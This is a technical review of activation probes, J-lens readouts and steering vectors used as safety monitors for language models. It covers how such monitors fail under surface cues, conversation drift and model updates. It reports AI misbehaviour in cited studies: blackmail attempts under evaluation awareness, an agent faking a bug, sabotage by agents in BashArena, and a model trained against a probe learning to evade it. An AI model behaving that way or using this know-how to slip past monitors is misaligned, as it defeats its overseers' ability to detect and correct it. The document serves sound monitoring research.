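In the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda objects that the ablation may only stop the model from writing certain words. A model that never writes "this is a test" in its reasoning can't react to that sentence later. In that case, the result would show the effect of the written reasoning, not of an internal belief. He would expect stated awareness to fall by a large amount even if someone just removed the tokens for those words from the output vocabulary.

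He still expects some real effect, because the model never attempted blackmail in the roughly 52 original runs where it didn't mention a test. At the rate seen after ablation, about 7%, the chance of no attempts in 52 runs is about 2%. This makes it less likely that the missing words fully explain the result, though runs in which the model happens not to mention a test may differ in other ways. A clearer control would block the same words in the output while leaving the activations alone.

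Another ablation by Gurnee and colleagues has a better comparison. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections and tested it on summaries of work in which an agent had faked a software bug. Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the vectors of 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. Since the untrained model's score didn't change, general damage is unlikely to explain the rise.

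The comparison was harder to interpret on the deception test mentioned earlier, because removing such vectors also raised the untrained model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48. Part of the rise in the trained model's score may therefore be unrelated to what it learned.

### Detecting a concept and steering with it

Adding a probe's vector to the activations often doesn't change the model's behaviour, though it should if the vector tracks what the model uses. On Gemma-2-2B, Billa trained probes that classified a concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet adding concept vectors at early layers had no effect on the probability of the target word. The model could still use the information in early layers, because later layers may transform it first. Failed steering shows only that adding a particular vector at a particular layer doesn't produce the expected output.

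Billa found that the logit lens predicts steering success better than a probe does. Across 24 pairs of opposing concepts, the rank correlation between the logit lens's best accuracy and the strongest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model. Concepts such as continents were easy to steer, while odd and even numbers were not.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the effect of steering into three factors. Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token, let r be 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others, and let J be the Jacobian from the activation to the logits in one particular context. For a small added vector v, the total probability of the concept's words changes by about

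σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × corrₚ(r, Jv)

The standard deviations and the correlation are taken over the vocabulary, weighted by p. Capacity, σₚ(Jv), measures how much v changes the output overall. Responsiveness, σₚ(r), is low when the concept's words are very unlikely or already almost certain. Alignment, the correlation, measures how far the change favours the concept's words over others.

Suppose v raises the logit of one concept word by 0.1 and changes no other logits. If the word starts with a probability of 10%, capacity is 0.03, responsiveness is 0.3 and alignment is 1. Their product is 0.009, so the probability rises to about 10.9%. If the word starts at 0.1%, the same logit change raises its probability only to about 0.11%.

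Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Steering had 84% less effect when capacity was low and 95% less when responsiveness was low. Low alignment could make a vector suppress the concept it was meant to promote. The best direction for promoting a concept changed with the context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, even in late layers. A fixed vector can therefore work well in one context and fail in another.

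Shafran and Geva then trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the most capacity. Steering with these "causal probes" worked 17% to 118% better than steering with ordinary probes, depending on the model, and often about as well as steering with a difference of means. Their median accuracy at detecting concepts was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. That raises the error rate by more than half, from 6.2% to 9.6%, though Shafran and Geva describe the drop in accuracy as small. Ordinary probes evidently gain accuracy from information that has little effect on the model's output, and there is no reason to exclude that information from a monitor.

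Good steering vectors can also be poor detectors. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, two standard fine-tuning methods each learned one direction per layer that steered the model effectively. As detectors, these directions averaged 68% to 74%, barely better than random directions.

Successful steering is weak evidence that a direction has any special role if the steering method can compensate for a poorly chosen direction. With a fixed strength, random directions steered Llama-3.1-8B successfully in about 25% of cases, compared with 74% for RFM vectors. When a second learned vector set the strength separately for each token and layer, random directions reached 61% to 63% and RFM vectors 84%. Much of the improvement for random directions must come from the learned strengths, since the directions were still random.

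### What an ablation can and cannot prove

Steering tests whether adding a vector is enough to change a model's behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on that direction in the model's existing activations. In 2026, an experiment on refusal and sycophancy in four model families found that vectors could steer a behaviour without being necessary for it. On Gemma-2, removing the difference-of-means vector for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. The experimenter then recomputed the vector after removing the direction along which activations varied most within each class. Ablating this new vector lowered the refusal rate by 17 points.

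One explanation is that the original vector mostly tracked something else that differed between the two sets of prompts. Suppose refusal moves activations by (1, 0), but the prompts that lead to refusal are also longer, which moves them by (0, 3). The difference of means is then (1, 3). A refused prompt of ordinary length is at (1, 0), and removing its component along the difference of means leaves (0.9, −0.3). The vector detects refusal well in the original data, but removing it leaves 90% of the refusal signal.

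Nanda's team saw a similar difference with a named concept. In Qwen's J-lens readouts, Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" tended to appear on ambiguous sentences. Subtracting a multiple of their vectors made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme, but removing the vectors' components had little effect. Nanda expects ablation with J-lens vectors to remove only a fraction of a concept, because the vectors are noisy estimates. Subtracting a larger multiple can compensate, but it also adds more of the vectors' error.

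Ablating the direction may have no effect because the vector misses most of the concept, because the model holds another copy of it, or because later layers compute it again. A change in behaviour is stronger evidence that the model uses the direction, but it can also come from general damage or from overlap with other concepts.

Removing a component sets the score to zero, which may be far outside its normal range. If harmless texts average 5 and texts with the concept average 6, a score of zero doesn't simulate a harmless text. Setting the score to 5 would better test whether the model uses the difference.

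Ablations are most informative when they include controls that could disprove the claim that the model uses the direction. A researcher can remove equally large components along unrelated concept vectors, check that the model's other abilities survive, and test whether restoring the component restores the behaviour. Swapping one concept for another has an advantage over ablation because the researcher can predict a specific new answer. If the model is asked how many legs a spider has, damage might stop it from answering 8, but is unlikely to make it answer 6 whenever the researcher swaps in "ant".

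### When a direction counts as a representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three philosophical criteria for saying that part of a network represents a property: the activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. A state that merely correlates with a property can't misrepresent it. But if a model's "Spanish" state appears on a Portuguese passage, and the model then answers questions as though the passage were Spanish, the state misrepresents the passage's language and explains the model's error.

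When the model answers questions about a passage, the language swaps come close to meeting all three criteria. The J-lens shows the right language, the answers depend on it, and artificially changing it produces the corresponding wrong answers. When the model continues the passage, the same J-lens vector carries information but does not meet the criterion of use. Whether a direction counts as a representation can therefore depend on the task.

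*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets a stricter standard for beliefs, under which a belief-like state should be accurate on subjects the model knows about, coherent across related statements, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. Coherence would require, for example, that the scores for a statement and its negation be consistent. The truth vectors that Marks and Tegmark found in early layers of LLaMA-2-13B fail this test, because a vector fitted to plain statements tended to label true negations false and false ones true. Most of the deception probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested tracked obedience instead of truth, and they failed when the obedient answer was false.

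A monitor for cyberattack requests needs a direction that carries information about the request, whether or not the model uses that direction. A probe that detects attacks through a trace the model does not use is as good as any other, as long as the trace appears reliably in real traffic. Requiring the model to use the direction could even make the monitor worse, as the higher error rate of causal probes shows.

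A monitor for evaluation awareness is meant to detect whether the model takes a prompt to be a test, so validating it also requires evidence that the model uses the direction and that the direction can misrepresent the prompt. For example, a real user's maths question might look like a benchmark item and trigger the alarm. The alarm is correct if the model has mistaken the question for a test and behaves accordingly, but false if only the probe has responded to the format. Knowing that the question came from a real user doesn't distinguish these cases. Intervening on the signal can help by showing whether the model's behaviour changes with it.

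Even this monitor may need only a reliable correlation in conditions where someone has checked it. If its alarms have always coincided with behaviour that changes under testing, a developer can act on them without settling what the model represents. But there are few independent labels for checking a probe for hidden deception or unspoken suspicion, so developers have to rely partly on causal evidence that the model uses the direction. That evidence also gives a reason to expect the correlation to hold on new prompts, since a probe that reads what drives the behaviour is less likely to depend on an accidental feature of its training texts.

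## When a validated probe stops working

A probe's vector and threshold stay fixed after validation, but the requests, the conversations and the model can all change. A probe may also have relied on the wrong feature from the start without this showing up in the test data. Resetting the threshold fixes only some of these failures.

### Surface cues

Harmful and harmless training texts often come from separate collections that differ in wording as well as harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last token's final-layer activation for texts from such collections. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same collections but fell sharply on harmful prompts from other collections. With Llama-3.1-70B, a classifier trained on the harmful set ForbiddenQuestions and the harmless set Alpaca classified 99.4% of held-out prompts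 correctly, but recognised only 0.4% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench.

That is far worse than guessing. A likely reason is that ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. A classifier that only learned to tell questions from commands would do well on the held-out prompts and label nearly all of AdvBench harmless.

To test for such cues, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers labelled only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o then paraphrased cleaned prompts from two of the collections, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, although the content was harmless in both versions. Single alarming words also caused errors, with a false positive rate of 40% to 80% on harmless questions such as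 "How to kill a Python process".

The experiments by Wang and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that the problem is inherent to probing. Their harmless training prompts were ordinary ones, and they used the cleaned prompts only for testing, so nothing in training discouraged the shortcut. When asked directly whether prompts were harmful, three of the models classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in AdvBench and another harmful set as harmful. The obvious remedy is to add harmless prompts worded like harmful ones to the training data, and to test on new prompts of the same kind. Von Klinski and colleagues similarly trained a deception probe on examples that separated honesty from obedience.

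Two controls that take little compute can reveal surface cues that a probe might be using before it is deployed. One is a classifier that only counts words and short phrases, which scored between 84% and 100% on Wang and colleagues' held-out prompts. The other is the same probe on a barely trained model. *harmfulness directions in olmo 1* fits harmfulness vectors to checkpoints from a model's training and reports a very high AUROC even near the start, when the model had learned almost nothing. The harmless prompts again came from Alpaca, and the post suggests that the high score may be a result of how the test was set up.

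J-lens vectors need no labelled texts, but they respond to wording too. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, models copied an unrelated sentence after a prompt that named a concept. On two of three kinds of task, just mentioning the concept put it at the top of the J-lens readout on most trials. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference. A monitor for "bomb" may therefore raise an alarm when a user simply mentions a bomb.

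### Changes during a conversation

A direction can also reverse its meaning partway through a conversation. This differs from the long-prompt failures in the Gemini study, where ordinary tokens diluted a signal that was still there.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a logistic regression to separate factual from non-factual answers in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" with "Yes" or "No" already filled in, and read the activation at the answer. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, their measure is

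margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where a⁺ is the correct answer and a⁻ the wrong one. A negative margin means that the probe tends to rate wrong answers as more factual.

Telling the model it was "opposite day" and giving two examples was enough to make the probe's margin negative. The probe might have been tracking which answer the prompt called for, so the researchers refitted it with opposite-day prompts in the training data. They then replayed two conversations, one about the model's consciousness and one in which the model talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The new probe still worked on general science questions, but its margin turned negative on questions about each conversation's topic.

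Recalibration can't fix this. Suppose the correct answer to a question scores 3 and the wrong one −2, and the conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2. No threshold now puts the correct answer on the factual side and the wrong one on the non-factual side. Reversing the probe's sign would fix this question but make the probe misclassify answers to the general questions in the same conversation.

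The model's answers also changed. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero after the conversation, while accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the probe's scores swung back and forth as the model took each side. Science fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the direction follows the role the model is playing, and that the model's underlying knowledge may not have changed. A lie detector built on such a direction could miss falsehoods that fit the role.

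The study covers few conversations, and the researchers chose dramatic ones, so it gives no estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and small in the 4-billion one. Replaying a script had about the same effect as a conversation the model produced itself, so the problem is fairly easy to test for. A developer can replay long conversations, insert questions with known answers at several points and track the margin for each topic. A developer can also rescore a suspicious statement in an empty context, where the probe worked well. This takes an extra run of the model and only works for statements that make sense on their own.

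### Changes to the model

Fine-tuning changes a model's activations but does not update the stored concept vector v. If fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to every activation, each score changes by v·δ. The ranking of texts and the AUROC stay the same, but the error rates at a fixed threshold change. If fine-tuning instead changes the direction in which the concept shifts activations, the scores of texts with and without the concept move closer together.

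For example, let harmless scores average 0 and harmful ones 3, both bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 2.33.

| Update | AUROC | False positive rate | Harmful texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1.0% | 75% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 0.98 | 3.4% | 88% |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.2% | 57% |
| Concept direction turns by 60° | 0.86 | 1.0% | 20% |

In the last row, the average harmful score falls to 3 cos 60° = 1.5 and the harmless scores don't change. The number of false alarms would stay the same, so a developer who watched only false alarms would not notice that the probe's detection rate had fallen by more than half.

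*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) measures real changes of this kind by running the same prompts through a model before and after an update, with the probe and threshold fixed. Safety fine-tuning changed the error rates more than a comparable amount of general fine-tuning did. But the false positive rate stayed within the paper's twofold limit between Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version, even though Das and Fioretto had earlier reported lower probe accuracy at most layers for the same pair. They advise retraining probes after fine-tuning and recalibrating them after model updates.

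Retraining usually works because the model's activations still contain the information the probe needs. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), probes refitted on the updated model's activations recovered most of the lost performance. The size of the loss depended on both the concept and the training. Fine-tuning for privacy did the most harm to probes for private information, while safety training left a probe for refusal comparatively stable. Developers should be especially careful with a probe when an update targets the same concept.

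Refitting may fail if the update removes the difference between the classes' activations. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues) shows that guard models, which are language models trained to classify content as safe or unsafe, can lose all their safety alignment after fine-tuning on entirely benign data. If harmful and harmless texts no longer produce different activations in such a model, a new probe cannot separate them.

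An update can also change what a direction does. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, so a change in a feature's activation was not enough to explain a change in behaviour. The experimenter who ran the 2026 ablation tests on refusal and sycophancy reports the same gap between detecting a behaviour and suppressing it under fine-tuning. Causal evidence therefore needs rechecking after an update, even if the probe is just as accurate.

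A model trained against a probe can also learn to evade it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a fixed probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behaviour persists.

### Concepts that need several directions

Some concepts don't fit a single direction in any version of the model. Henry cites work by Engels and colleagues that found circular representations of temporal concepts, which don't break down into independent one-dimensional features. Suppose the seven days of the week lie at equal distances around a circle. A probe pointing at Wednesday gives a day at angle θ from it, present at strength r, a score of

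r cos θ

A probe for Wednesday scores 1 on Wednesday at strength 1 and 0.62 on Tuesday at the same strength, because the two directions are 51° apart. A threshold of 0.8 separates them, but Tuesday at strength 2 scores 1.25 and causes a false alarm.

A linear probe cannot detect some other categories even when every day has the same strength. A threshold on a dot product cuts the circle along a straight line, so it can select any run of consecutive days, but not Monday and Thursday alone. A probe for "any day of the week" performs even worse, because the seven positions average to zero and so the difference of means within the circle's plane is zero. Two perpendicular scores s₁ and s₂ can detect this category, since s₁² + s₂² is large for every day. The monitor still needs only two dot products and a nonlinear rule for combining them.

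A more relevant case for a safety monitor is a category with several distinct forms. Henry also cites a finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that refusal occupies cones, each made up of positive combinations of several directions. If a harmful category has k equally common forms, each along its own direction perpendicular to the others, a difference of means points equally towards all of them. Each form then scores only 1/√k of what it would score on its own vector.

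With four forms, this halves the separation. In the example above, detection would fall from 75% to 20%, the same loss as from a 60° turn. Running four separate probes and taking the highest score would catch about 58%, with thresholds raised to keep the overall false positive rate at 1%. This assumes that the four probes' scores vary independently on harmless text.

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* reports that safety-relevant behaviour is not concentrated in a linear subspace separate from general learning. The finding covers activations as well as weights, since prompts with different safety implications activate overlapping representations. A probe can still work without a separate subspace, as long as its scores differ between the classes it has to tell apart.

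### Information the model uses without naming it

A low score may mean that the model is using a concept in a form the probe doesn't detect. Gurnee and colleagues tested this for J-lens vectors by showing Sonnet 4.5 the same passage after each of two questions. One question asked for the next word, which required sensitivity to some property of the text, and the other asked the model to name that property. The researchers then checked whether the property's name appeared in the J-lens's top ten at each token of the passage.

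In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for that word, the model answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readouts. When the model was asked for the part of speech instead, related words appeared at three positions. Similarly, "past" never appeared while the model continued a past-tense story, but it did when the model was asked when the events took place. The same pattern held for dialect, register, grammatical number and tone. For instance, the model continued a British-spelled passage with "colour", although the name of the dialect appeared at few positions or none.

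The test used ranks in a full readout, so a word outside the top ten could still have had a raised dot product. A probe trained on labelled sentences would probably have done better, at least for tense, because such a probe responded strongly to past-tense text in the researchers' other tests. A developer can pair a J-lens vector with a probe trained on labelled examples of the same concept.

Concepts can also drop out of the readout quickly. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of 80 unrelated words, the J-lens's top 25 at any one comma included only about six of the words read so far. When a list switched from one category to another, such as animals to colours, the old category disappeared within a few words. The model can still retrieve earlier words through attention, so a low score at one position is weak evidence about the rest of the conversation.

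Gurnee and colleagues do not call J-lens monitoring sufficient, for these reasons and others, including that the lens is restricted to single tokens and that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass it. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model doesn't always use the space that the J-lens reads and that the lens approximates this space imperfectly. The review still says that the J-lens and its successors could become standard tools for auditors.

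How much a low score means depends on the monitor's detection rate. Suppose 10% of a group of conversations involve a hidden intention, and a monitor detects 40% of these, with a false positive rate of 1%. Among the conversations that raise no alarm, 6.3% still involve the intention, so the lack of an alarm lowers the probability by little more than a third.

### Checks on a probe in use

A developer can set the threshold using fresh harmless examples from live traffic, which contains wording, languages and conversation lengths that the training data may lack. If only 100 conversations in a million are harmful, treating all of them as harmless barely affects a threshold meant to flag 1%. It greatly affects a threshold meant to flag 0.01%, because there could be as many harmful conversations as harmless ones above that threshold. At the lower target, someone has to read the highest-scoring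 conversations and remove the harmful ones.

The sample also has to be large. With n harmless conversations and a false positive rate f, the expected number of false alarms is nf, and the typical relative error of the measured rate is about 1/√(nf). For a sample of 10,000, that error is about 10% when the rate is 1% and about 32% when the rate is 0.1%.

When live traffic contains few harmful cases, the developer can't use it to measure how many the probe misses, so they also need a stored set of harmful examples. After every model update, the developer should run both the traffic and the stored examples through the old and new models to find out what repair the probe needs. If the AUROC is unchanged but the false positive rate has moved, a new threshold is enough. If the AUROC has fallen, the developer should refit the vector. If the refitted vector also does poorly, the remaining options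 are another layer, a nonlinear probe or a monitor that reads the text.

**Several independent probes.** Two probes that each miss 25% of harmful texts would together miss about 6% if their errors were independent, but 25% if they failed on the same texts. Changing the type of classifier does little to make errors independent. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Gemma-3-4B, a support vector machine, a logistic regression and a small neural network all scored between about 23% and 30% on cleaned prompts, because they were trained on the same data. Probes trained on different collections, or one trained on labels and one taken from the J-lens, are less likely to share a weakness. A model update can still damage all of them at once, because they read the same model.

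**Closer review of a sample.** In a cascade like those Cunningham and colleagues tested, the second classifier checks only the conversations the probe flags, so it can't catch harmful ones the probe misses. To find those, a developer has to review some conversations the probe didn't flag. If reviewers read 10,000 of these at random and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 300 in a million, which is still three times the rate of 100 in a million. For rare harms, a developer can learn more by reviewing conversations that scored just below the threshold and by adding test cases with known answers to the traffic.

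A language model used as a reviewer can also be wrong. *Telling FIBS* compares probes with language-model monitors on BashArena, a set of command-line tasks in which AI agents may attempt sabotage. To save money, the monitors read only every fourth step and the last one, or 26% to 28% of all steps. On those steps, one of the probes caught more sabotage than any monitor at a 1% false positive rate, for every agent tested. Some monitors also refused to judge some steps, or their provider blocked the request. For some monitors, the researchers counted these refusals as the highest level of suspicion, which avoids missing sabotage but can add false alarms. A developer who relies on a language model for review needs a similar rule for refusals, and a person to settle cases where the probe and the reviewer disagree.
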